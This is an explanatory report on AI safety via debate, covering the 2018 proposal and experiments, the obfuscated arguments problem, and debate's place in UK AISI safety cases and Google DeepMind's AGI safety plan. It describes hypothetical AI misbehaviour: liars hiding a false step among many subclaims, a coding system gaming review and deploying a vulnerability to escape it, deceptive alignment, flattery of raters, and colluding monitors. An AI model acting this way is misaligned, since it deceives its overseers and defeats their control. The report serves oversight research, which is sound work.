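# Debate in the Safety Plans of Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute

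## What is AI safety via debate, and what did its authors claim in 2018?

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer or check. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in May 2018. Google DeepMind has since included it in its published plan for safe advanced AI, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has sketched how a developer might use debate training to argue that a system is safe. Both start from the 2018 paper and have to deal with a problem that OpenAI researchers encountered soon after it.

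### The problem of checking the expert

If someone who knows no physics hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays according to how good the answers look, the physicist has a reason to make them look good, which is often less work than getting them right. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on OpenAI's debate research in late 2019, uses this case to explain a difficulty in training AI systems partly on human ratings. When raters cannot tell correct answers from merely plausible ones, the training favours plausible ones. The field calls this the problem of scalable oversight, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time.

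In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. Other tasks are beyond the person's ability, but the person can recognise success, as in the paper's example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. In still harder tasks, the finished answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong, and someone would have to criticise that too. Debate continues this exchange until it reaches something a person can judge.

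### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Two debaters, both AI systems, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements and decides who won. One instruction the paper suggests is that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing".
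5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training adjusts each debater to win more often.

In the paper's running example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater cannot think of another statement that would change the judge's mind. The judge's early impressions do not decide the debate, because the judge may have forgotten about passports when Bob first suggested Bali.

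Some of these rules differ from those of a debating society. Nobody assigns the debaters a side, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater who abandons an argument halfway loses. To win, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, however many the opponent has made, so the debate can stay short.

The two debaters can be copies of one model playing against itself, the method that produced superhuman Go programs. Because human time is expensive, developers can also train a separate model to predict the judge's verdicts and use it to score most of the games. Once trained, the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer without a debate. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, stressed in an interview with Filan (2021) that a single transcript gives little reason to believe the winner, because the loser may have missed the decisive objection. Over many games,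 however, debate should provide a training signal that favours correct answers.

All of this depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The authors hoped that, if the claim held, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could in every equilibrium of the game (a state in which neither debater can gain by changing its strategy). They also hoped that ordinary training methods would find such equilibria, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures. They presented the claim as an empirical question whose answer might vary between settings.

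### One path through the tree

The full case for an answer is a tree of every argument, objection and reply. For a hard question, the tree is far too large to show to anyone. A debate follows one branch from top to bottom, and "AI safety via debate" argues that this branch can be evidence about the whole tree if strong opponents choose it.

Their example of counting primes shows how, and it also works with small numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the count into the primes below 50 and the rest. The true counts are 15 and 10, so to reach 26 Alice has to misstate at least one of them. Bob points to a false count, Alice splits that half again, and at least one of the new counts must also be false. After about seven halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice had said 25 at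 the start, Bob would have had no false count to point to. For a range of a billion numbers, the procedure takes about 30 halvings, and the judge still does only a little addition and one primality check.

The idea can be stated precisely in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The judge is modeled as an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Theorists usually treat such algorithms as feasible. Alone, H can solve problems in the class P. If one AI system proposes a solution x and H only checks it, H can handle NP, the class of problems with checkable solutions. With an opponent, H can settle statements of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that Alice has a move x such that H accepts no matter what reply y Bob gives. Each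 extra round adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the question's length, H can settle the problems in PSPACE, the class of all problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The proof is short because, by a standard theorem, every PSPACE problem can be written as such an alternating chain, which has the same structure as a debate.

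The theorem depends on the assumptions that both debaters play optimally, that they have unlimited computing power, and that the judge, though slow, never makes a mistake. In the prime example, the judge has little to do because Bob does an enormous amount of computation. He has to know the true counts to say which half is false, and for numbers of n binary digits the best algorithm the authors knew takes on the order of 2^(n/2) steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later identified this as a limit of the original framework, because the honest side may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. The 2018 authors called their complexity results analogies and did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem gave them the more modest hope that human supervision need not be what limits a system's abilities.

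### The experiment with digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate worth judging, so "AI safety via debate" tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a handful of randomly chosen non-black pixels. The debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a total of six in one version and four in the other. The debater whose digit the network scored higher won.

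| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar may change story | Honest wins, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column shows the main result. The honest debater faced a demanding test, because it played a separate game against each of the nine possible lies on every image and lost the image if any lie succeeded. Forcing the liar to commit accounted for about half of the gain with six pixels and more than two thirds of it with four. The honest debater won only 51.0% of the time when it moved first with four pixels and the liar did not have to commit.

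This is weaker evidence for debate in language than the percentages suggest. The debaters could reveal only true pixels, so the liar could mislead only by choosing which ones to show. The authors also did not train the debaters. They used a search procedure that simulated 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge, which comes close to assuming the optimal play that real training would have to find. The experiment does show that, with near-optimal play on both sides, a judge who sees very little can do much better when two opposing debaters choose the information than when it is chosen at random.

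A second game was closer to real argument. Two people who could see a photograph argued in ordinary language about whether it showed a cat or a dog. The human judge could not see the photograph, but each player could reveal one pixel. The honest player tended to win these informal games. According to OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post that accompanied the paper, the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed falsehood quickly is hard. The post left formal trials to later research.

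### What the authors left open

Irving and colleagues wrote that debate in natural language was only a proposal. They worried most about the judge, because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and some sound reasoning may depend on concepts the judge lacks. They thought debate would work above some threshold of judging ability, but did not know whether humans met it.

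They also had no proof that training would settle at an honest equilibrium. They described a possible cycle in which both debaters learn honesty, forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. They conceded that even near an equilibrium, the case that debaters would be honest was "far from a solid argument". Debate might also require so much computation that developers would prefer less safe methods that require less. They did not present debate as a remedy for other failures, such as a system misbehaving in situations unlike its training.

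### Obfuscated arguments

OpenAI then tried the game on people. In experiments in late 2019, debaters who understood physics argued over puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics* before judges who did not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. One puzzle was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

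Free-form debates fell short of that because dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. The team then required debaters to break their arguments into explicit claims. The next round dealt with one disputed claim, and the verdict depended on the last and narrowest dispute. To stop debaters from shifting their meaning, the rules also let them question a copy of their opponent frozen at an earlier point in the debate, which human teams could only approximate. These changes helped but left one problem unsolved.

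Barnes and Christiano named the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* in 2020. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find with feasible effort, even though both know the conclusion is wrong.

A dishonest debater might defend a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, only one of which is false. The honest debater knows from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong, but neither debater can tell which subclaim is false. If the honest debater can challenge only one and picks at random, she has a 1 in 100 chance of exposing the false one. Otherwise, the judge examines a true subclaim, finds nothing wrong with it and declares her opponent the winner. Training on those verdicts would strengthen the dishonest strategy.

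It does not help much to change the rule so that the judge sides with any debater who insists there is a flaw somewhere. A dishonest debater can then say the same about a true conclusion that rests on 100 true subclaims. Whether the argument is flawed or sound, the judge sees a long argument, one debater vouching for it, another doubting it, and a sampled step that looks fine. To have even odds of catching a single false subclaim among 100, the judge must check 50 of them. If there is time to check them all, the debaters could write out the whole argument without holding a debate.

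Such arguments are not hard to build. To defend a false claim F, pick a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. Each half can be split again in the same way, so seven levels yield 128 subclaims, only one of them false. Barnes and Christiano also give a version that uses a number far too large to factor, though a fast test shows that it has prime factors. The liar claims that it has none below some value X and none above it. An opponent who reliably knew which half to attack could factor the number. This is the halving game from the prime-counting example, except that Bob no longer has unlimited computing power and cannot say where the lie is.

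They did not think this particular trick would fool a judge, because the liar's argument looks so unlike an honest one. They were more worried about the physics debates, where, as far as they could tell, a debater could construct an honest-looking obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. A commenter asked whether they had shown these arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, and they replied that they had not done so systematically. The finding therefore rests on a small group's experience with one kind of puzzle, though the logical construction does not depend on physics.

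Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hope had been "overly optimistic". They argued that when debaters have limited computing power, one can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few. In complexity terms, this replaces PSPACE with MA, roughly the class of claims whose complete proof is short enough to write down and check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fix that works under added conditions, but Barnes responded that it should not much change anyone's view of whether the problem is real.

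### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AISI takes this definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard and applies it to AI systems in training or deployment. Because the claim is specific to a setting, a case for a research assistant on an isolated computer does not cover the same model with internet access. The evidence can include experimental results, mathematical arguments for why a training method works, and the failure of a motivated team of testers to break the safeguards. A developer who wanted to use debate in a safety case would have to show that debate training had made the system honest enough for its intended use, and would have to address the problem of obfuscated arguments.

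## How did debate move from OpenAI to Google DeepMind and the UK institute?

Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 paper, worked at OpenAI, then at DeepMind, then at AISI, and published on debate from each of them. Google DeepMind kept working on debate after he left, so both it and AISI have been developing the idea since 2024, partly through joint papers.

| Organisation | Irving's post | Period |
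|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | Co-lead of a group using neural networks to prove theorems | 2015 to 2017 |
| OpenAI | Member of technical staff, lead of the Reflection Team | 2017 to about 2019 |
| DeepMind | Lead of the Scalable Alignment Team | About 2019 to December 2023 |
| AISI | Research Director, later Chief Scientist | April 2024 to 2026 |
| Resolution, a nonprofit | Cofounder and chief scientist | From 2026 |

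Most of these dates come from Irving. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that he joined OpenAI in 2017. According to his blog post *Reflections on AISI*, he left DeepMind in December 2023 and officially started at the institute in April 2024. He moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in about 2019, a date inferred from UKTN's trade-press report *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024), which gives his time at OpenAI as two years. The names of his teams come from LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*.

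### From amplification to debate at OpenAI

When Irving arrived at OpenAI, Paul Christiano was working on a scheme called amplification. In it, a person who can't answer a hard question breaks the question into smaller ones, and those into still smaller ones, while a model learns to answer all of them. The complete tree of questions would be exponentially large, so training expands only parts of it.

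Irving said in March 2026 that debate began as a change to Christiano's amplification scheme, on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. He thought amplification was a great idea, but that some questions would need very deep trees of subquestions. If a second player argued with the first and helped choose which subquestions to open, the trees could be much shallower and training quicker.

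Debate also drew on ideas from outside alignment research. Irving, who had a background in theorem proving, borrowed from complexity theory the intuition that a weak party can check the work of a strong one. Another influence was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which combined learned heuristics with an explicit search through possible moves. Irving told 80,000 Hours that its success gave the OpenAI researchers some "emotional licence" to design alignment methods around explicit reasoning. Until then, they had doubted that strong systems would work that way, because writing out the reasoning seemed too slow.

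In 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell, who later worked on the character of Anthropic's Claude models, published a call for social scientists to enter AI safety and run debate experiments with people. The main worry in the 2018 paper was the human judges, and researchers could start testing them without any machine learning by having people play the debaters too.

Irving hired Beth Barnes, whose experiments with human debaters at OpenAI led to the discovery of obfuscated arguments. According to Irving, nobody had predicted the problem from theory. The debaters found the tactic while debating, and the theoretical account came afterwards. He told 80,000 Hours that he had not fully understood the problem until a couple of years before the interview.

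That is a good result for a research programme that needed no AI systems, and it makes the lack of follow-up work more surprising. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that he regretted not bringing about much more work of this kind after Barnes's experiments. He recalled years afterwards when "nothing was happening".

### Where the other OpenAI contributors went

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group that Jacob Hilton now runs. ARC is trying to formalise how to check AI reasoning that falls short of a proof, and how to notice when an AI system relies on a consideration nobody anticipated. The problem is close to the one debate addresses, but ARC's approach is different.

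Dario Amodei became chief executive of Anthropic. Irving says the two disagreed about alignment while they were still colleagues, and sketched the disagreement on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as it was scaled up. Irving expected a shift somewhere between human-level and superhuman systems, and pointed out that none of the available data comes from beyond that shift. This report has only Irving's version of the exchange, which he gave about seven years later. If this is accurate, one of the three inventors of debate never relied on the method as heavily as Irving did.

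Barnes was still following the problem she had found in 2025, when she gave her sceptical response to the proposed fix.

### DeepMind and the quiet years

Irving's Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind worked on the safety of advanced AI broadly and of language models in particular. Debate did not become one of its large projects, and Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that he "failed to get it started" there.

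Irving did work on Sparrow, a model that mostly answered factual questions. By about 2022 it had become fairly good at avoiding racist statements. The researchers then trained it to write poetry as well, and found that it still avoided racism when answering factual questions but would readily write horrible racist poems. Irving tells this story to explain why he distrusts the expectation he attributes to Amodei. If good behaviour does not carry over from questions to poems, it may not carry over to tasks beyond human ability either, and developers would need some way to keep giving accurate feedback on those tasks. This is the case for scalable oversight in general, and Irving kept making it while there was little work on debate itself.

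Experimental work on debate slowed more than theoretical work. In 2023 Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras published doubly-efficient debate, a protocol that removes the original theory's need for an honest debater with unlimited computing power. In slides presenting the work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues added that a realistic theory must account for human judgement being noisy and expensive. They also wanted the honest side to win against a liar with unlimited computing power.

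Their final slide named two theoretical problems for future work (obfuscated arguments and questions that human judges systematically get wrong) and called for experiments on debates between language models. Researchers at the two institutions took up all three over the next two years.

By 2024, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team had made amplified oversight one of its three main bets. Amplified oversight is the company's name for methods that use AI systems to help people oversee AI systems, and it is broader than Christiano's amplification. The team was running experiments in which language models debated each other, and it planned to train models to judge the debates better.

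The reasons the work took hold there at that point are less well documented than the fact that it did. Irving's influence doesn't fully explain it, since he says he had tried and failed to start the work, although the 2023 paper shows that he had at least two collaborators before he left. Improvements in language models may have mattered more. In 2018 researchers had to use pixels and human volunteers, but by 2024 they could cheaply have two language models argue about a text in ordinary English. This is a guess about motives, but it fits the timing.

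### Irving joins the UK institute

The UK government founded AISI in November 2023, after its AI Safety Summit, and called it the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. In February 2024, UKTN reported Irving's appointment as research director and described him as still a Google DeepMind researcher, but by his own account he had left the previous December.

Irving's stated reasons for joining the UK institute had little to do with debate, and none of his three accounts of the move presents the institute as a place to revive it. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that technical work close to policy had an even greater shortage of people than safety work in general. He had also felt uneasy working inside companies, where safety research can speed up AI progress as well as make it safer. TIME quoted him as saying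 that without sufficient progress on the technical side, "I need to work on coordination instead." When 80,000 Hours asked about the move two years later, he again named policy as the main reason.

When Irving started at AISI, most of its technical work was evaluations, which test whether models have dangerous abilities and whether their safeguards hold. While deciding whether to join, he had asked what he would do there if other people already had evaluations covered. Asked for his own ideas, he wrote a long list on a whiteboard. He was soon spending most of his time on safety cases for loss of control, the risk that an AI system escapes human oversight and causes severe harm.

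Debate was a small part of that programme at first. When AISI described its plans for safety cases in 2024, it mentioned debate as one of three oversight methods that might or might not work for superhuman systems. It had begun working with two unnamed AI companies, and with outside groups on subjects such as interpretability (reading a model's internal workings) and AI control (containing a model that may be untrustworthy). The plan gave no particular reason to expect that the institute's alignment research would begin with debate.

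### The alignment team

By May 2025 AISI had an Alignment Team, which started with debate. Its exact founding date is uncertain. In an undated talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau introduced it as "a new team at AISI" and mentioned a draft safety case based on debate, so the talk probably took place before the institute published its sketch in spring 2025.

On 7 May 2025, *UK AISI Alignment Team* (Hilton, 2025) introduced a series of posts on debate. Benjamin Hilton described the team's initial focus as using scalable oversight to train honest AI systems, combining theory about the equilibria of training with experiments on its results. Hilton, Jacob Pfau, Marie Buhl and Irving wrote both the research agenda and the safety case sketch.

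Two other posts in the series cover the two theoretical problems on the 2023 slide. Irving wrote one about systematic human errors. The other, from June, is by Irving and Brown-Cohen and presents prover-estimator debate, a protocol meant to deal with obfuscated arguments. Pfau had described the protocol as "led by Jonah Brown-Cohen at GDM" (Google DeepMind).

The clearest link between the institutions is AISI's answer to the main known problem with debate, which came from a project led by a Google DeepMind researcher, who wrote it up with the institute's chief scientist. The collaboration predates AISI's alignment team, since Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had already published together while Irving was at DeepMind. Because some of the same people worked on debate in both places, the institutions' agreement that it is promising is weaker evidence than two independent assessments would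 be.

Pfau explained that the team wanted to break a safety case into separate problems that many researchers could work on at once, and that debate divides naturally in this way. Researchers would need to prove that the training game rewards honesty at equilibrium, then show that training reached that equilibrium. He added that someone could put a different oversight method into the same structure and find many of the same problems. The documented commitment was therefore to safety cases, with debate as the first example the team worked through. Irving's long history with debate probably partly explains why the team chose it, though neither Pfau's talk nor Hilton's introduction gives this as a reason.

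The institute soon began to pay for alignment research elsewhere. In August 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund that gave grants of £50,000 to £1 million that year. OpenAI and Microsoft joined the fund's coalition in February 2026, and OpenAI committed $7.5 million for independent research on risks from misaligned AI. Sydney Levine, a scientist at Google DeepMind, sits on the advisory board, according to DSIT (2026), the UK's science and technology ministry. These ties concern alignment research in general, and OpenAI's grant is not evidence that it had resumed work on debate.

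In March 2026, Irving still thought the field had lost valuable time, though he said of the lapsed research that "now we're trying to do it again." He told The Cognitive Revolution that AI developers had done "hardly any work" on obfuscated arguments, and that the 2025 paper on the problem contained a flaw, which he and his colleagues were correcting.

### A further move in 2026

A few months later he left AISI. He said he was leaving because living in the United States again would be better for his partner, and the San Francisco Bay Area was the other place besides London where he could do his work.

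In June 2026, *Import AI 461* reported that researchers from AISI's Alignment Team had joined with Timaeus, an alignment theory group, to form a nonprofit named Sequent (Clark, 2026). Two weeks after the launch, they renamed it Resolution because a friend of Irving's had started a formal verification company called Sequent about a month before they did. The founders include Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from the Alignment Team, so at least two of the four people who wrote AISI's 2025 research agenda had moved again. Resolution has since received $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

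Debate is a smaller part of Resolution's plan than it was of AISI's agenda. Resolution lists it with amplification and another method under scalable oversight, which is one area in a portfolio that also includes learning theory, game theory and the study of models' personas. The founders expect each area to have gaps that another might fill. For example, they say that showing debate's equilibria are safe would be useless if practical training could not reach them, so they want learning theory and game theory to help determine which equilibria training does reach.

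They considered joining an AI company but decided against it, partly because they might find only obstacles to alignment, in which case "it is easier to be loud from the outside". They also thought safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical.

AISI continued its alignment programme after they left. In August 2026, The Alignment Project was still offering researchers support from the institute's Alignment Team.

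## What is debate's role in Google DeepMind's safety plan?

Google DeepMind published its plan for safe advanced AI in April 2025. Debate's role in the plan is to help people give a model accurate feedback during training when the model's work is too hard for them to check.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) present the plan as a research agenda with many open problems. They prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches someone at the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They find it plausible that developers will build such powerful systems by 2030. Most of the plan concerns two ways these systems could seriously harm humanity, which are misuse, where a person deliberately uses the system to do harm, and misalignment, where the system knowingly does harm that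 its developers did not intend. One example they give of misalignment is a model whose confident answers survive human scrutiny although the model knows they are wrong. Debate is part of their response to misalignment.

### Two lines of defence

The first line of defence is to train a model that pursues the goals its developers intended. Shah and colleagues divide this work into three parts: amplified oversight, which produces feedback; guiding model behaviour, which uses that feedback to train the model; and robust training, which identifies the situations the feedback must cover for the model to behave well in new ones.

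The second line of defense is for a model that turns out misaligned anyway. The company would treat it much as a security team treats an employee it doesn't trust, by restricting what the model can access and monitoring what it does.

Debate is a form of amplified oversight, which is part of the plan's first line of defense. It could also have a smaller role in the second. Shah and colleagues suggest screening all of a deployed model's outputs with a monitor that needs little compute, then passing the most suspicious ones to a more capable monitor that needs more compute and might use amplified oversight. They treat this use separately from training because catching bad outputs in deployment supports a different argument for safety.

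### How good the feedback should be

Amplified oversight aims to make a person's feedback on an output as good as if they understood every reason the AI system had for producing it and had unlimited time to reflect on the decision. For a move by AlphaGo, the feedback should be as good as that of someone who knew everything the program had taken into account and had as long as they liked to decide whether the move was good.

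The target comes from a more ambitious principle called informed oversight. If people knew everything an AI system "knew" when it produced its outputs, and always judged those outputs correctly, they could rule out misalignment. Amplified oversight aims for this on one input and one output at a time. Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly, to include factors in the model's internal workings that the model cannot put into words, but not facts the system never had. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user without having been told that the user is at a funeral, they count the joke as a mistake, not misalignment.

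Samuel Albanie, one of the plan's authors, said on Filan's podcast that the team avoided the usual name, scalable oversight, partly because people had used it for many different things. He said debate is "kind of a canonical method" under either name.

Nobody can consult the ideal judge in this definition, so for tasks beyond human ability, researchers can't check a method's verdicts against the right ones. They need some other reason to trust the method, which helps explain why debate's theory matters so much to the plan.

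### From demonstrations to debate

Shah and colleagues arrive at debate through a series of methods, moving to the next when the previous one stops working. The 2018 paper follows a similar order, but by 2025 researchers had tried every method in the series on language models.

1. **Demonstrations.** When people can do a task cheaply, a model can learn by imitating them. Good demonstrations are often expensive, though, and they don't show the model how one answer compares with another.
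2. **Ratings.** People can instead compare answers that the model has written, which is easier than writing their own. Developers train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions to reward the first. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it breaks down when raters can't tell which answer is better.
3. **AI critiques.** A model can point out possible mistakes to the rater. The plan cites a 2024 experiment by McAleese and colleagues, in which people checking model-written code caught more bugs when they had a trained model's critiques. But a critique can also be wrong, and the rater may be unable to check it.
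4. **Debate.** Another copy of the model can criticise the critique, as in the 2018 proposal.

Debate can also fail. Shah and colleagues wrote that whether lies are easier to refute than to tell was still a major focus of research, and they considered obfuscated arguments an unsolved problem.

The main example is an AI system trained to write legal contracts that might run to several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that such a contract did what the client wanted, so labeling even one training example would be too expensive. A second AI system, trained to find flaws in contracts, could point to a few lines, and a person could quickly decide whether those lines went against the client's wishes.

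The example shows how much work debate might save, but it is a favourable case because the flaw fits in a few lines. A harmful effect produced by hundreds of clauses together would be much harder to demonstrate. The person also learns little if the second system finds no flaws, since the contract may be sound or the system may have missed something. Training is supposed to make a finding of no flaws more informative over time by rewarding the second system for the flaws it finds, but this requires the second system to keep up with the drafter.

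In weak-to-strong generalisation, developers leave flawed human feedback as it is and change other parts of the training, hoping that the model will learn what people meant and not copy their errors. Shah and colleagues also considered this approach, but they were more hopeful about improving the feedback through debate than about understanding and controlling how models generalise.

Google DeepMind planned to focus its amplified oversight work "most heavily on debate", because debate's theory allowed it to study the oversight of superhuman systems before such systems existed and because language models had become good enough for experiments. It said its preference for debate over weak-to-strong generalisation currently came from its belief in debate's theoretical properties. The experiments it reviewed gave weaker support. Their results were mixed, and debate helped little when the judge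 had access to the same information as the debaters.

### Flawed rewards and unfamiliar situations

Debate addresses only specification gaming, one of the two sources of misalignment the plan identifies. Specification gaming occurs when the reward or the training data encourages behaviour the developers don't want. The other source is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but leads it to act badly in new situations.

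In one of the plan's scenarios, developers train an AI system to write code and reward it according to how many of its pull requests (proposed code changes) go into use. Human programmers review the code but miss subtle faults, so the system learns to take shortcuts when the reviewers are unlikely to notice. This is an example of specification gaming. Debate could help because an opposing model would explain the faults to the reviewers, who could then withhold the reward.

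The system in the scenario has also learned the wrong goal, which is to get its pull requests deployed whether or not the code is good. During training, this goal and the intended one are both consistent with the rewards. Later the developers give the system more permissions and less oversight, and it deploys a change with a vulnerability that lets it release code without any review. Reviewers assisted by debate might well have rejected that change if they had seen it. But accurate feedback on the training examples does not show what the system will do in a situation unlike any of them.

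The plan addresses this second problem with robust training, which includes searching for inputs that make the model fail, training on them, and continuing to train after deployment. Albanie confirmed to Filan that the team uses robust training to target goal misgeneralisation.

He also expected good amplified oversight to be "extraordinarily expensive", which is one reason the plan has a separate part on how to use feedback. If each verdict took a full debate, developers would have few verdicts and would need to learn as much as possible from each. A judge's preference between two answers gives the model about one bit of information, even if the judge thought about it for hours. Written criticism could teach the model more.

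Shah and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't want, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. The system may behave well during training and testing to avoid being caught. They attribute deceptive alignment to a combination of specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and growing capability, which means accurate feedback would remove one of the causes. Feedback that fully met the plan's target would also reveal that the system was behaving well only to gain trust, because the judge would understand all its reasons. A real debate would reveal this only if the opposing debater, which may be a copy of the same system, could recognise the deception and chose to expose it.

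### Biased judges and reasons nobody can state

Shah and colleagues hypothesize that people can correctly judge the narrow questions on which a debate ends, but they acknowledge that people may be systematically biased even about fairly simple questions.

They give the example of length. Models trained to predict human ratings tend to score longer answers higher, even when the answers are no better. Raters may be looking for informative answers, which are often long, or they may simply like long answers or judge by length when they are tired. A model trained on those scores can raise its reward by writing longer answers. Similarly, raters who favour answers that match their own opinions can teach a model to flatter its users. Debaters could learn to exploit the same biases, since training rewards them for persuading the judge.

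Shah and colleagues propose either avoiding questions on which people are extremely biased or correcting the verdicts afterwards. Correcting the verdicts would require a model of how human judgement departs from what people would endorse on reflection. Shah and colleagues call learning such a model "ambitious".

Shah and colleagues also worry about good judgements that have no short justification. A model may rely on statistical patterns in a huge dataset, or on concepts it has learned from experience that have no concise description. For example, a medical model might learn to recognise a dangerous illness from small changes in hundreds of measurements. An honest debater might be unable to explain the diagnosis to a judge, while its opponent offers a simple but wrong explanation. They think amplified oversight should take such reasons into account even when nobody can state them, but they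 do not explain how debate could do so.

Help from AI can also make a rater less careful. If a model gives the rater answers with persuasive explanations, the rater may start deferring to it every time, and human involvement would then add little. The plan keeps people involved in training, evaluation and monitoring, and lets them delegate some judgements as they come to trust the AI systems more. It leaves open what form their involvement in a debate should take.

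### A preference for methods that could be ready soon

Because AGI might arrive by 2030, Shah and colleagues want their approach to be "anytime", meaning that developers could implement its safety measures quickly if they had to. They therefore focus on methods that fit easily into current model training. They accept some flaws in these methods because ones with stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready in time. They still consider longer-term research worth funding, including work on formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of a system.

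Debate fits this preference only partly. It uses language models, reinforcement learning and human judgements, all of which developers already have. But debaters have to learn to make and answer arguments over several turns, in a game with an enormous number of possible strategies. Judging a debate also takes more concentration than rating an answer, and Shah and colleagues think language models may need considerable extra training to do it well. Researchers were still working on these problems in April 2025, so a developer who suddenly needed debate could not have just added it to its training.

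Albanie told Filan that uncertainty about timing was a reason to keep a variety of projects, although some would make little sense if progress were very fast. The plan does not specify whether debate would still make sense in that case.

Shah and colleagues also assume that AI abilities will grow without large sudden jumps as computing power and research effort increase. They therefore want methods that work for the next several increases in scale, and leave systems far beyond those for later. If they are right, debate's task would be easier, because the judges would be only somewhat weaker than the debaters and researchers could test debate again as the gap widened. But Shah and colleagues also warn that AI systems might speed up AI research itself, in which case there could be very little time between those tests.

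### An argument from incentives

The plan describes four types of safety case that a developer could make about misalignment.

| Type | Argument | How the authors assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause severe harm even if it tried. | Suitable for current models, but perhaps not for long |
| Supervision, or control | People would notice harmful outputs and prevent the harm. | Concrete, but AI monitors might collude with the system |
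| Incentives | The training process led the system to pursue the intended goal. | Unclear how to cover the situations it will meet in deployment |
| Understanding | Analysis of the finished model shows that it produces only safe outputs. | Far from possible at present |

Evidence from debate would fit most naturally into the incentives argument. A developer would try to show that training had rewarded honest answers and penalised dishonest ones, and that the system had therefore probably learned to be honest. The argument's weak point is goal misgeneralisation, because even perfect rewards in training do not determine how the system will behave in other situations. Shah and colleagues say it is unclear how a developer could show that training had covered enough of the situations that matter.

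They place arguments about training incentives among the more speculative options, which need substantial further research. They think a developer could considerably increase confidence in its system by showing that training did not encourage goals such as seeking power or hiding bad behaviour. This might not be a complete safety case, but it might let the developer rely less on arguments from inability or control.

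### What Google DeepMind has said since

Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the plan "hasn't changed very much in outline". The balance of the work has changed more. An earlier Google DeepMind recruitment post gave amplified oversight and interpretability as examples of the team's work on AGI alignment. By July 2026, the team expected to spend a growing share of its effort on putting research into practice, mainly through control and an area it calls deep alignment.

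Deep alignment means working with the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, to align current models in ways likely to carry over to future ones. The team previously avoided such work because it thought current models were a poor guide to future risks. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain that they now expect today's models to resemble the systems that will substantially speed up AI research. They also want to be prepared in case near-future Gemini models do that research themselves.

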